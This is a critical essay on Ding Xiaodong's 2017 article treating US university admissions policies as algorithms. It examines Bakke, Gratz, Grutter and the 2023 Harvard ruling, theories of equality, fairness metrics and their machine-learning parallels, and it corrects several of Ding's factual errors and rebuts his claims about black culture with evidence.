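# Ding Xiaodong on algorithms, discrimination and US affirmative action cases

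## Ding's earlier work on discrimination and the American cases he chose

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a professor of law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He works on digital law, which covers personal data, online platforms and automated decisions, and came to it from constitutional law and the study of discrimination. In *算法与歧视* ("Algorithms and Discrimination"), published in *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学), Ding (2017) treated the admissions policies of American universities as algorithms and used the US Supreme Court's rulings on them to ask whether any algorithm can be neutral about equality. He concluded that none can, because every algorithm contains a value judgment.

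Ding wrote the article early in his career. He holds a doctorate from Yale Law School, according to the author's note in his English article *Personal Data Protection*, and was an assistant professor at Renmin in 2016. Most of his work on data came later. *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* (Wang and Ding, 2021) explains the main features of China's then-new Personal Information Protection Law. He was a full professor by the time of *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* (2025), which discusses how tort law should deal with harm done through networks, data and AI.

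### Two articles on discrimination

Chinese discrimination law was still new when Ding began to write about it. Yan (2012), in *重思中国反就业歧视法的当代兴起*, traced it to the Labour Law of 1994, which first gave workers a right to equal employment. The Employment Promotion Law of 2007 added a chapter on fair employment and let victims sue. Zhou (2012), in *从身高到基因* ("From Height to Genes"), studied 92 cases that courts and arbitrators decided between 2001 and 2011. The cases covered twelve grounds of discrimination, including hepatitis B, sex, age and looks. He found that the law still lacked a clear standard for what it prohibited.

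Ding's 2014 article, published in the same journal as his 2017 one, has a title that translates roughly as "In Search of a Legal Standard for Anti-Discrimination and Equal Protection, Starting from the Disparate Impact Standard". A rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The idea comes from American employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court let workers challenge a written employment test under the civil rights statute without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. Five years later, in Washington v. Davis, the Court refused to extend the idea to constitutional claims, which require proof of intent, so a test can violate the statute without violating the Constitution.

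In a note to his 2017 article, Ding recalls that his 2014 article also used the principle of educational equality to question autonomous admissions (自主招生) in China. Under this system, universities chose some students partly by their own assessments, outside the ordinary ranking by score in the gaokao, the national university entrance examination. Yin, Zhou and Lu found evidence for this kind of worry in *谁更可能被自主招生录取* ("Who Is More Likely to Get In by Autonomous Admission"), which used survey data from 2010 and 2011 to compare students admitted by the two routes at one Beijing university. Those who came in by autonomous admission were more likely to have well-educated fathers in good occupations, higher family incomes and urban homes. Data from one university are limited evidence for a national conclusion, but a disparate impact standard is meant to catch this pattern, in which an admission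 route favours a social class without explicitly selecting for it.

In *重新理解年龄区分* (2016) ("Rethinking Age Distinctions"), Ding argued that China should not, for the present, extend discrimination law to age, although Chinese scholars and the public widely expected it to. His first reason was that employers use age as an easily available proxy for things they can't know in advance, such as how quickly a candidate will learn a job or how long they will stay in it. He therefore saw an age limit more as a way of filtering information in a market than as discrimination against an identity.

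Ding then argues about fairness from a life-cycle theory, which holds that a fair comparison is between people's whole lives. On this view, a person whom employers turn away at fifty has already benefited from the same preference for younger workers at twenty-five. Ding adds that older people as a whole are not a weak group in the labour market. He expects that a legal ban on age discrimination would help a small older elite and might harm some of the older people who are badly off.

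The point about filtering isn't enough to support the conclusion. Employers can also use race or sex as a cheap proxy, and discrimination law exists partly to stop them. The life-cycle argument distinguishes age from race, because anyone who lives long enough passes through every age, which isn't true of race. But that argument assumes that employers' preferences stay the same over a working life. A generation that started work when employers preferred seniority and reached fifty when they preferred youth would be disadvantaged both times.

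### Why admissions policies

Ding opens the 2017 article with an observation from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, co-author of a well-known book on big data, that big data systems are designed to put efficiency ahead of exactness and correlation ahead of causation. He then asks what could make their results fair, especially when a public body relies on them. Outsiders struggle to answer this because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets and public agencies often keep theirs unpublished. A reader can't find out, for example, why a news app sent her one story and not another.

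Admissions cases offered a way around this. When a rejected applicant sues, the university has to explain to a court how it chose, and the judges then argue in published opinions over whether the method was fair. Ding grants that his three cases are older than the idea of big data and that the judges never used the word "algorithm". But he argues that the universities handled a great deal of data by different procedures, and that the argument over whether those procedures were constitutional was in substance about the ethics of algorithms. The cases also suited his interest in legal interpretation, since each one raises questions about both a selection rule and the meaning of a constitution.

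"Algorithm" in this article thus means any settled procedure that turns data about people into a decision, including an admissions policy that staff apply by hand. This is broader than ordinary usage. *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding, 2022), published five years later, also uses a narrower description, "decision-making mechanisms for human-machine interaction". The broad definition fits some of his cases better than others. A table that awards 20 points for one trait and 10 for another is an algorithm by any definition, but an admissions officer judging a file follows a procedure only loosely, and a colleague might judge the same file differently. For the same reason, the lawsuits revealed the exact size of a points bonus but no equivalent figure where staff weighed race as one consideration among many, because those policies had no published weight for it.

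### Equal protection and strict scrutiny

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1868) forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". For a long time the clause did little for black Americans. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under the doctrine of "separate but equal" in Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), and did not reject that doctrine for public schools until Brown v. Board of Education (1954). Ding summarises Brown as a ruling that treating a race differently violates the amendment. His summary is broader than the Court's decision, which concerned segregated schools, and it leans toward one side of a later dispute over what equality means.

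After the civil rights movement of the 1960s, many universities adopted affirmative action policies, which give members of disadvantaged groups, here mainly racial minorities, an advantage in selection. Ding gives his Chinese readers two translations of the term, roughly "equal-rights policy" and "corrective policy". Supporters valued the policies for bringing in more minority students and improving the position of minorities in society. Opponents saw them as a new form of colour discrimination against white and Asian applicants.

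American courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications and a less demanding test to classifications by sex. In Adarand Constructors v. Peña (1995), the Supreme Court confirmed that strict scrutiny covers every racial classification, including one meant to help a minority. A public university that considers race has to show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that its means are narrowly tailored, relying on race no more than that interest requires. A university can meet the first requirement and still fail the second, and the decisions in the cases Ding chose depended on the second.

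### Bakke, Gratz and Grutter

The medical school of the University of California at Davis used a quota, reserving 16 of its 100 places each year for a special programme for disadvantaged members of certain minorities, who competed only with one another for those places. Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom the school had rejected twice, sued. The ruling in Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978) has no majority opinion on the main question. Four justices would have upheld the programme, and four thought it broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with each group in part, so the Court struck down the quota and ordered the school to admit Bakke, but universities could still give race some consideration. Ding notes that lawyers have commonly treated Powell's opinion as authoritative.

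Powell rejected correcting society's past discrimination as a compelling interest, but he accepted student body diversity, which he derived from the academic freedom implicit in the First Amendment. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *平权法案司法理念对大学招生方式的影响*, describe the same shift from compensatory justice toward diversity in the Court's affirmative action cases generally.

Davis lost because of the means it used. A minority applicant could compete for all 100 places, but a white applicant could compete for only 84, whatever else was in his file. Powell contrasted this with the policy of Harvard College, which was not a party to the case. Harvard used individualized review, in which staff judged the whole file and race could count as a "plus" alongside such things as exceptional talent, work experience, leadership, maturity and an ability to communicate with the poor. In Powell's view, an applicant rejected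 under that policy had no constitutional complaint, because the college had fairly weighed everything he had to offer. Powell illustrated the difference with three hypothetical applicants, an example the Court returned to in 2003.

That year it decided two cases about the University of Michigan on the same day. Michigan's undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150, and 100 points normally secured admission. A Michigan resident received 10 points, the child of a former student 4, and a black, Hispanic or Native American applicant 20. The score determined whether the college admitted, postponed or rejected most applicants, though a review committee could set aside files with unusual features and compare them without regard to the total. Jennifer Gratz, a white applicant whom the college had rejected, challenged the policy.

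In Gratz v. Bollinger the Court ruled for Jennifer Gratz. Every applicant from the listed groups received the same 20 points, a fifth of the number normally needed for admission, regardless of what they would bring to the college. The majority concluded that this made race decisive for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant. Committee review did not save the system, because the committee handled only exceptions and the university decided most applications by score. The university also argued that it had too many applications to read each one the way its law school did, but the majority replied that administrative difficulty could not make the system constitutional.

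The law school received about 3,500 applications a year for some 350 places. It gave no fixed points for race. Its staff considered college grades, law school admission test scores, letters of recommendation and activities, and could also consider race. The policy aimed for a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they would not feel isolated. Barbara Grutter, a white applicant the school rejected, argued that the policy gave applicants from some minority groups a far better chance than those from less favoured groups.

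Grutter lost by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority in Grutter v. Bollinger, held that a critical mass was not a quota, because the school had fixed no number or percentage. She cited the share of black, Hispanic and Native American students, which varied from year to year. The school also often admitted white applicants whose grades and test scores were lower than those of minority applicants it had rejected. O'Connor concluded that race was one factor in an individual judgment, and that the policy was narrowly tailored.

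For Ding's purpose, the Michigan cases are unusually easy to compare because they shared a university, a declared aim, a court and a legal test, and differed mainly in the selection rule. Only two of the nine justices, O'Connor and Stephen Breyer, were on the winning side in both cases, so the distinction between a points bonus and individualized review depended on their votes.

O'Connor wrote that she expected racial preferences in admissions to be unnecessary in 25 years. Fisher v. University of Texas (2013), the latest admissions ruling that Ding cites, kept the Grutter standard. The Court ended the preferences twenty years after Grutter, in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023). The *Virginia Law Review* article *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* describes that decision as "invalidating the use of race in college admissions".

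## The 2017 argument that the weight given to race matters more than the form of the rule

Ding begins his criticism with an example of three imaginary applicants that the Supreme Court relied on in part to justify individualized review. It comes from a description of Harvard College's admissions policy that Justice Powell attached to his opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). Harvard's committee has only a few places left. A is the child of a successful black physician and is very promising academically. B, who is also black, grew up in a poor inner-city neighbourhood with semi-literate parents and has lower grades, but has shown energy and leadership. C is white and has extraordinary artistic talent. If the committee had already admitted many black students like A and few like B, it might prefer B, and in the opposite situation it might prefer A. C's talent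 might put him ahead of both.

Ding retells this loosely. In this version, A's parent is a physicist, and Powell compares how the three would fare under each policy. At Davis, A would be almost certain of a place and B and C would have almost no chance, while at Harvard C could beat them both. The passage in Bakke makes no such comparison. Davis would also have been a poor example, because its quota was for disadvantaged applicants and so formally favoured B over the physician's child.

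Twenty-five years later, in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), Chief Justice William Rehnquist of the U.S. Supreme Court applied a different policy, Michigan's points table, to the three applicants. A and B would each get 20 points for race, while C would get at most 5 for his talent, even if it rivalled that of Monet or Picasso. The review committee would change little. It would never see A's file, because the college would already have admitted A on points, and C would need at least 70 points from other sources before a counsellor could refer him. Rehnquist took this as further evidence that the table left no room for individual judgment.

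### The charge of mathematical error

Ding calls the Court's reasoning a basic error, and his section heading calls it a mathematical one. He argues that both kinds of policy exist to admit more black and other minority students, so both must raise those students' share of places and lower the share of white and Asian applicants. How much race affects an applicant then depends on how strongly the university wants to favour the group. A's chances barely improve under a points table that adds little for race, but they improve a great deal if staff who read whole files lean heavily toward minority applicants, even without assigning any numbers. Ding concludes that nobody can show that individualized review considers race less than a points table does.

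Justice David Souter had made much the same argument in his Gratz dissent, which Ding doesn't cite. Souter argued that Powell's "plus" factors must have some value, and that the college was doing with a numbered scale what the law school did by reading files. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, an abridged version of the opinions for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington ask whether the distinction between the two Michigan cases is sound.

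Michigan's account gives Ding some support. Before 1998 the college used grids of grades and test scores, and the instructions for a single cell could be to admit a minority applicant and postpone a white one. The university said replacing the grids with the points table had changed "only the mechanics, not the substance" of how it considered race. But both were mechanical rules, so this shows only that a preference can persist when one table replaces another.

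Invented numbers make Ding's claim easy to test, though he offers no calculation himself. Suppose that academic work earns A 90 points, B 78 and C 88, and that C's talent should earn another 12. The university can vary how much weight it gives to race and how many of those 12 points it counts.

| Invented rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent counts for at most 5, race for 20 | 110 | 98 | 93 |
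| Talent counts for at most 5, race for 2 | 92 | 80 | 93 |
| Talent counts in full, race for 20 | 110 | 98 | 100 |

C gets the last place under a points table that gives 2 points for race. He loses it to A when race has a weight of 20, even if the university considers everything he has to offer. Ding is therefore right that the overall preference depends on the weight, and that a points rule doesn't by itself exclude C.

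The first and third rows differ only in how they treat talent, though, and C moves from behind B to ahead of B. With two places left, that would decide which of them got in. Between A and C, the treatment of talent decides who gets the place only when race is worth between 3 and 10 points. If talent counts for at most 5, C beats A as long as race is worth less than 3 points, and if talent counts in full, C beats A as long as race is worth less than 10.

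### What a points table can't do

A defender of Ding could answer that a cap on talent is just another weight. Michigan could have raised its limit for artistic talent from 5 points to 12 and kept its table. It already gave more points for some other qualities. According to O'Connor's concurrence in Gratz, academic factors could earn up to 110 points and everything else up to 40. An outstanding essay was worth at most 3, but a recruited athlete received 20. A white athlete could therefore match the bonus that A and B got for race, but a white painter could not.

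The choice between A and B is harder to reproduce. An equal bonus for both cancels out, so in the invented example A leads B by 12 points however many points race is worth. A university could add points for poverty, but Michigan gave its 20-point bonus to anyone with at least one of several traits, including race and attendance at a disadvantaged school. As O'Connor described the system, B's school would have added nothing to the 20 points B already had.

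Harvard's committee could also change its mind about A and B as the class filled up, because B's value to the college depended on whom it had already admitted. A table that scores each applicant separately can't reflect that unless staff keep rewriting it. O'Connor accepted that a university could vary the weight of a quality from year to year with the mix of students and applicants, but she objected that points fixed in advance prevented staff from assessing what each person would contribute. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have banned any use of race in admissions, also thought the table allowed too little consideration of nonracial differences among minority applicants.

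Ding's objection defeats the Court's claim that race counts for less under individualized review, but not its claim that such a review can consider differences between people that a table ignores. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) came close to giving up the first claim. Justice Anthony Kennedy had objected that race probably decided the outcome for many minority applicants below the top range of grades and scores. O'Connor replied that the same was true of Harvard's policy, and of any policy that used race as one of many factors.

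Powell hadn't tried to measure the weight given to race either. Time's *Bakke Wins, Quotas Lose* reported that he conceded a flexible policy might be a subtle way of disguising a quota, but presumed that universities would act in good faith. His opinion allowed evidence to rebut that presumption.

### The law school's figures

O'Connor had noted that the law school admitted some nonminority applicants ahead of minority applicants with better grades and test scores, and she took this as evidence that race had a limited role. Ding answers that the white students may have had special talents and the rejected minority students may have had little to offer beyond their grades. The invented example supports this answer. If race is worth 9 points, which is still a large bonus, and talent counts in full, C beats A by 100 to 99 despite weaker academic work.

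Rehnquist examined the same evidence in his Grutter dissent. The law school had counted 69 minority applicants rejected between 1995 and 2000 despite having a grade average of at least 3.5 and a Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score of at least 159. He found 67, of whom 56 were Hispanic, 6 black and 5 Native American. In 2000 the school admitted all 12 black applicants who had scores of 159 or 160 and a grade average of at least 3.0, but only 2 of the 12 Hispanic applicants in that range. Among applicants with scores from 151 to 153 and the same minimum grade average, it admitted 14 of 23 who were black and 1 of 16 who were Hispanic.

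Ding doesn't use these figures, although they are the best evidence in the opinions for his argument. They compare applicants with similar grades and scores, and suggest that race could weigh heavily, and differently for different groups, in a process with no published weights. Michigan's points table, by contrast, gave all three groups the same 20 points. However, these figures involve small numbers and leave out the essays, recommendations and experience that the law school also considered.

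He relies instead on another part of the dissent, which compares each group's share of applicants with its share of those admitted. Ding says only that the two were very close. Rehnquist gave these percentages:

| Year | Black: applicants / admitted | Hispanic: applicants / admitted | Native American: applicants / admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9.7 / 9.4 | 5.1 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| 1996 | 9.3 / 9.2 | 5.1 / 4.6 | 0.8 / 1.1 |
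| 1997 | 9.3 / 8.3 | 4.8 / 3.9 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| 1998 | 8.6 / 7.9 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 1.1 / 1.4 |
| 1999 | 7.3 / 7.1 | 4.5 / 3.8 | 0.7 / 1.0 |
| 2000 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 4.9 / 4.2 | 1.0 / 1.1 |

Rehnquist thought the match too precise to come from mere attention to numbers. He called the aim of a "critical mass" a sham, since the school admitted only 13 to 19 Native Americans a year and never explained why so few were enough. He thought the school was trying to admit each group in proportion to its applications. The majority replied that the three groups' combined share of each class ranged from 13.5 to 20.1 percent between 1993 and 1998, which didn't fit a quota. But that range describes the students who enrolled. Rehnquist pointed out that a school controls its offers but not who accepts them, so offers are the better measure of how it selected students.

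Ding takes the figures to show that the policy was not essentially different from a quota or a points bonus, but they don't establish that much. Matching shares mean that the school admitted black applicants at about the same rate as applicants overall, 26 percent against 27 percent in 1995. A process that ignored race would produce the same result if every group applied with equally strong files. The evidence of a preference is the law school's statement that it would have admitted significantly fewer minority students without considering race. Even with that statement, the shares cannot show how much weight race had in any one decision. Unlike Davis, the school also did not hold to a fixed percentage, and the black share of those it admitted fell by about two points over the six years.

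A single weight can also matter far more to the applicants it favours than to the rest. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in Gratz quotes the legal scholar Goodwin Liu, who argued that substantial preferences have little effect on white applicants' odds when white applicants greatly outnumber minority applicants and there are far more applicants than places. Rehnquist's figures allow a rough check. In 2000 the law school made 158 of its 1,249 offers to members of the three groups. If it had given all 158 to other applicants, their admission rate would have risen from 36.7 to 42.1 percent. Ending the preference would have shifted fewer offers, because some of the 158 would have been admitted anyway. The effect on a white applicant close to the borderline could still be much larger than average.

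### After 2003

Ding cites Kwasi Enin, a black student whom all eight Ivy League universities admitted in 2014, as evidence that race still mattered after the Michigan rulings. He writes that Enin attended an ordinary high school, ranked 11th, scored 2250 on the LSAT and had won only school-level honours. Ding argues that this record would not have stood out among white or Asian applicants.

Enin's score was from the SAT, a test for undergraduate applicants that then had a maximum of 2400, not the LSAT, which has a maximum of 180. His score was therefore high, and his rank means little without the size of his class, which Ding doesn't give. Even with the right test and a full record, one successful applicant can't show how much race counted. That would require comparing him with white and Asian applicants whose files were similar, including the essays and recommendations, which Ding doesn't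 discuss.

Ding also states that all American universities adopted individualized review after 2003. Grutter allowed universities to consider race in this way but didn't require it, and state law barred some from doing so. O'Connor's opinion notes that California, Florida and Washington already prohibited racial preferences in admissions. Michigan's voters approved a ban in 2006. Public universities in Texas, Florida and California had also adopted percentage plans, which guaranteed admission to students above a certain class rank in every high school in the state.

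Ding overlooked the bans and so missed a useful test of his argument. A public university under a ban could keep reading whole files but could no longer give race any weight. He could have compared such a university's admissions before and after the ban, when the weight given to race changed but the form of the rule stayed roughly the same.

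## Two readings of equality and Ding's defence of the Court's compromise

A court that accepted Ding's criticism would still have to decide whether a university may favour minority applicants. Ding argues that no algorithm can settle this neutrally, because American lawyers disagree about what equality means. Under the anti-classification reading, the law forbids sorting people by race or a similar trait, whatever the purpose. Under the anti-subordination reading, it forbids keeping a group in a lower position, and may allow remedies that take account of race. Brown v. Board of Education is consistent with both readings because, as Driver (2024) explains, segregated schools classified children by race and also perpetuated racism by suggesting that black people were inferior. The readings conflict over affirmative action, which classifies people by race to improve a group's position.

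### The judges and scholars on each side

Ding draws the anti-classification argument mainly from Powell and Thomas. Powell wrote in Bakke that although the treatment of black Americans was the reason for the Fourteenth Amendment, its terms are general, so white people deserve the same protection. He refused to let universities use racial preferences to correct discrimination by society at large, an injury that he thought could be "ageless in its reach into the past". Ding adds that preferences make innocent white applicants, many from ordinary families, bear the burden of past discrimination, and may encourage other groups to press racial claims. Thomas objected that preferences stigmatise minority students, because other people will attribute their success to special treatment.

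Powell only partly fits this side. He applied strict scrutiny to every racial classification but let universities count race as a plus, which a consistent anti-classification judge would forbid.

Justice William Brennan wrote in Bakke for the four justices who would have upheld the Davis quota. He argued that courts should ask what a racial classification was for, because white people had no history of deliberate unequal treatment and didn't need special protection from majority politics. He wouldn't have approved every well-meant preference. Anderson (2024), in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, reports that Brennan's group would have required an important objective and means substantially related to it, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. Ginsburg argued similarly in her Gratz dissent, distinguishing policies of exclusion from policies of inclusion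 and listing continuing racial gaps in unemployment, poverty, health care and schooling. But she still wanted judges to look closely enough to catch a harmful classification presented as a helpful one.

Ding credits Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, with proposing the two readings under their present names in "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976). Fiss did draw the distinction, but Driver notes that he generally used different terms. He called the reading he criticised the "antidiscrimination principle" and his alternative the "group-disadvantaging principle". Under that alternative, according to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, courts would strike down laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups. The present labels came later, and were familiar enough for Balkin and Siegel (2003) to pair them in the subtitle of *The American Civil Rights Tradition*. Ding cites Fiss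 and follows his wording in saying that the Court equated equal protection with "anti-discrimination", which here means the anti-classification reading.

Ding also cites Reva Siegel, Fiss's colleague at Yale, who argued in 1997 that a colour-blind reading of equal protection entrenches racial inequality, much as "separate but equal" once did.

### Why Ding finds no neutral answer

Because of these disagreements, Ding rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a hard legal question can have one right answer. A race-blind admissions rule and a racial preference reflect opposing sides of the dispute, so neither is neutral. But disagreement alone can't show that there is no right answer, since one side may be wrong. Ding does show that choosing a rule requires a value judgment, and his claim about algorithms depends only on that.

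Ding thinks the position of Asian applicants makes a neutral answer even harder to find. American universities treated both Asian and black applicants unequally in the past, so a policy that aims to correct that history should favour both. Instead, he writes, Asian applicants need much better records than others to enter comparable universities, and affirmative action harms them more than it harms white applicants. He concludes that they may suffer unfairness with or without affirmative action.

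Some of his evidence for this is weak. He cites a Canadian magazine article and SCA-5, a Californian proposal that he describes as limiting Asian admissions. SCA-5 would have asked voters to lift the state's ban on racial preferences in public education, and it set no limit on any group. Ding also doesn't explain why a race-blind rule would be unfair to Asian applicants. Such a rule would remove the extra hurdle he describes, though it would do nothing about past discrimination.

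Ding then considers John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own race, class or talents. Someone who might turn out to be black, white or Asian would have no reason to favour one race. Ding replies that real people can't shed their identities, and that each group tends to believe it is the one treated unfairly. He compares them to people sharing a cake who all think their slice is too small, so no new way of cutting it will satisfy everyone.

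However, Rawls offered the veil to test reasons by asking whether someone would accept a rule without knowing whom it favoured. He didn't expect people to shed their identities. A better objection is that the veil doesn't settle this dispute. Someone behind it might choose a race-blind rule for fear of losing a place because of a racial preference, or choose a preference for fear of being born into a group that past discrimination had held back.

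Ding's claim resembles a well-known mathematical result about predictive algorithms. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe several ways to judge whether a model is fair to different groups. One can compare groups by how often the model selects their members, how often it makes mistakes about them, and how likely members with the same score are to have the predicted outcome. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group, a model that satisfies one of these measures usually fails another.

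Suppose that 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 20 of 100 in another. In the first group, a lender approves 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would not. In the second, it approves 16 of the 20 who would repay and 4 of the 80 who would not. In both groups, the lender has approved 80 percent of the applicants who would repay, and 80 percent of the people it approved will repay. But it has approved 20 percent of the applicants who would not repay in the first group and only 5 percent in the second.

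Ding argues that people disagree about which definition of fairness is right, whereas the mathematicians take certain definitions as given and prove that a model can't meet them all. Someone who cares about only one measure avoids the mathematical conflict but still has to defend that choice to people who prefer another.

### Interpretation as a craft

If no algorithm is neutral, the Court had no neutral answer available, so Ding judges its rulings largely by their social effects. He concludes, paradoxically, that the Court was wrong to think individualized review gave race less weight, but that it interpreted the Constitution skilfully and gave equal protection its best or least bad meaning.

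One reason is that the Court kept affirmative action lawful, which preserved a way for black Americans to improve their position. Ding supports this by citing the 2013 Fisher ruling, in which the Court sent the case back to a lower court. The Court's 2016 ruling in the same case, which upheld the University of Texas's use of race, would have supported him better.

The other reason is that the Court kept up an appearance of formal equality. Ding agrees with critics that "diversity" was a pretext, but thinks it was a useful one. Powell had derived it from academic freedom, so a preference could pass for a university's educational policy instead of compensation for a race. Other groups therefore gained no precedent for demanding compensation for their own histories. Individualized review also helped, because judging the whole file conceals a preference that a quota or a 20-point bonus would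 display. Ding expects this to make people more willing to believe that black students won their places in fair competition, which would reduce stigma and resentment. He notes that some liberal justices in Bakke saw no essential difference between a quota and a plus, but accepted that the public might find a plus easier to tolerate.

Ding calls this kind of interpretation a craft (技艺). A judge who practises it works within a country's own history to heal divisions and lead people toward agreement, instead of looking for a neutral method. Ding compares this with the work of Alexander Bickel, an American scholar who wanted the Supreme Court to lead society prudently. But he adds in a note that a divided decision may sometimes show more craft than a consensus. He doesn't say when, which makes it hard to tell what would count as a failure of craft.

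Other scholars have noticed the Court's concern with social peace. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found it in the opinions of swing justices, who upheld some race-conscious remedies and restricted others because they worried about social division. Ding cites this article only for the conservative fear of racial politics. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, suggest that Gratz and Grutter may have reduced resentment because rejected applicants could no longer tell whether a preference had harmed them.

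Ding offers no evidence that this happened, and his discussion of Kwasi Enin suggests the opposite. By Ding's account, every university used individualized review when Enin applied, yet Ding still inferred from an incomplete record that race explained Enin's success. When nobody can see how much race counted, people may suspect its influence in every case.

### The dissents in favour of openness

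Souter and Ginsburg supported racial preferences but objected to rewarding universities for hiding them. In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in Gratz, Souter criticised the percentage plans that the federal government had recommended to Michigan. He thought universities using them would be just as race-conscious as with the points table, but less honest about what they were doing and why. He wrote that equal protection can't become an exercise in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball".

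Ginsburg predicted that universities without an open preference would resort to "camouflage". They might encourage applicants to write about their cultural traditions or to mention that English was their second language, and teachers might emphasise a student's identity in their recommendations. She preferred Michigan's disclosed policy to one that achieved similar results "through winks, nods, and disguises".

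Some opponents of the preferences also disliked the concealment. In *The Affirmative Action Decisions*, Taylor agreed with Ding that concealment had long kept the preferences politically sustainable, but he condemned the Court for using it to protect them from public disapproval.

The disagreement is about whether a court may rely on the public not understanding a policy. Ding answers that openness could humiliate the people the policy should help. But a court can't give that reason publicly without defeating its purpose. Concealment also makes mistakes harder to correct, since anyone who thinks the preference is too large or too small has no figure to challenge.

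### Ding's claim about black culture

Ding's argument rests partly on the claim that after slavery, segregation and the radical movements of the 1960s, black Americans were at the bottom of the economy and had formed a culture that lacked discipline. He thinks this may largely explain why they remain behind other groups after years of affirmative action. He mentions a higher crime rate and young men in torn jeans rapping on street corners, and draws a contrast with hard-working Asian students, but he gives no data. In his view, the American taboo on discussing the subject usefully protects black people's self-respect.

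In her Gratz dissent, Ginsburg pointed to a different cause, noting that employers respond differently to equally qualified applicants of different races. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in an experiment published in 2004 by sending about 5,000 invented résumés, with randomly assigned names, to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50 percent more calls than those with typically black names, a gap that the applicants' discipline can't explain because the applicants didn't exist.

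Data on social mobility also fit poorly with Ding's account. In a 2020 study that linked tax and census records, Raj Chetty and three other economists found that black men earned less than white men whose parents had the same income in 99 percent of neighbourhoods. Black women earned about as much as white women from families with similar incomes. A lack of discipline throughout black culture would be an odd explanation for a gap that appears among men but not women. The study doesn't rule out every influence of family or community, though. The gap for men was smaller in low-poverty neighbourhoods where white residents showed less racial bias and more black fathers lived with their children.

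Ding's comparison with Asian Americans has a further problem. *Racial Stereotypes About Asian Americans and the Challenge to Race-Conscious Admissions* links the "model minority" stereotype to selective immigration, which brought unusually well-educated people from some Asian countries. Comparing their children with the descendants of slaves therefore can't isolate the effect of culture.

The defence can still hold without this claim, but it is weaker. Stigma and resentment depend on what other people believe about a preference, so hiding it could still reduce both. Ding would lose the argument that open compensation harms black Americans by encouraging them to blame history for their problems. He could still worry that every group would demand compensation, but a court could limit those demands by requiring evidence of specific discrimination.

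### The end of the compromise in 2023

The compromise ended six years after Ding's article, when the Court decided Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Anderson explains that the majority found the universities' diversity goals too vague for a court to measure and objected that the policies had no end point. The majority also found that the policies disadvantaged some applicants because of their race and relied on racial stereotypes. In 1978, Powell had accepted diversity as a justification but rejected societal discrimination, calling that injury "amorphous". The Court now applied the same word to diversity, and rejected it partly because of the vagueness that Ding had found useful.

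Roberts also called admissions "zero-sum", since a benefit for some applicants comes at the expense of the rest. This is close to Ding's premise that any preference for minority applicants must lower the share of places going to white and Asian applicants. Ding had praised the Court for softening the appearance of that trade-off, but Roberts treated the trade-off as a reason to forbid the preference. The dissenting justices replied that every applicant could earn credit for some kind of diversity, and that all students benefited from a diverse class.

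Hellman (2023) points out in *The Zero-Sum Argument, Legacy Preferences, and the Erosion of the Distinction* that Roberts's argument depends on effects. Harvard subtracted nothing from a white applicant's record, and race became a "negative" only because places were scarce. By the same reasoning, she argues, Harvard's preference for relatives of its graduates makes race a negative for non-white applicants, who would win more places if the preference ended. American law normally treats that kind of harm as disparate impact. Her argument gives Ding some support, because it means that even a majority opposed to racial classification had to look beyond the form of the rule.

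The compromise lasted 45 years, and the 2023 ruling doesn't prove that it was badly made, since a later court can overturn a good decision. But Ding had also observed that conservative justices broadly accepted affirmative action, and that acceptance didn't last. In defending the compromise, Ding also overlooked the Asian American applicants at the centre of the case against Harvard. He had argued that affirmative action harmed this group most, yet when he praises the compromise for reducing resentment, he is concerned mainly with relations between black and white Americans. Asian Americans' complaints still reached court even though the weights were not published.

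The Court didn't explicitly overrule Grutter, although Thomas wrote that it had done so in effect. It left open whether military academies may consider race in admissions. It also allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but warned them not to use essays to restore the old preferences. Calleros, in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, describes what remains as an individual assessment of character traits, including those applicants developed through experiences connected with race. Judges may find the limit on essays hard to enforce, since Ginsburg had expected universities to hide preferences there, among other places.

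### The same cases applied to machine learning

Three years before that ruling, Ho and Xiang had used Gratz and Grutter to warn that many fairness corrections in machine learning might be unlawful. A lender, for example, might set different credit-score cut-offs for black and white applicants, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Ho and Xiang thought courts would probably treat this as affirmative action, and saw little difference between a separate cut-off and Michigan's 20 points. The lender couldn't avoid the problem by imitating Michigan's law school, because any preference in a computer program has a size that someone can calculate. Ding valued individualized review because it concealed the preference, but Ho and Xiang feared that requiring such review could restrict affirmative action to decisions made by humans.

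Leaving race out can also make predictions less accurate. In an example that Ho and Xiang describe, minority students take fewer optional computing courses because they feel alienated in them, so the number of courses they take is a poor predictor of how well they would do a job. An employer whose model ignores race would still count that number against them.

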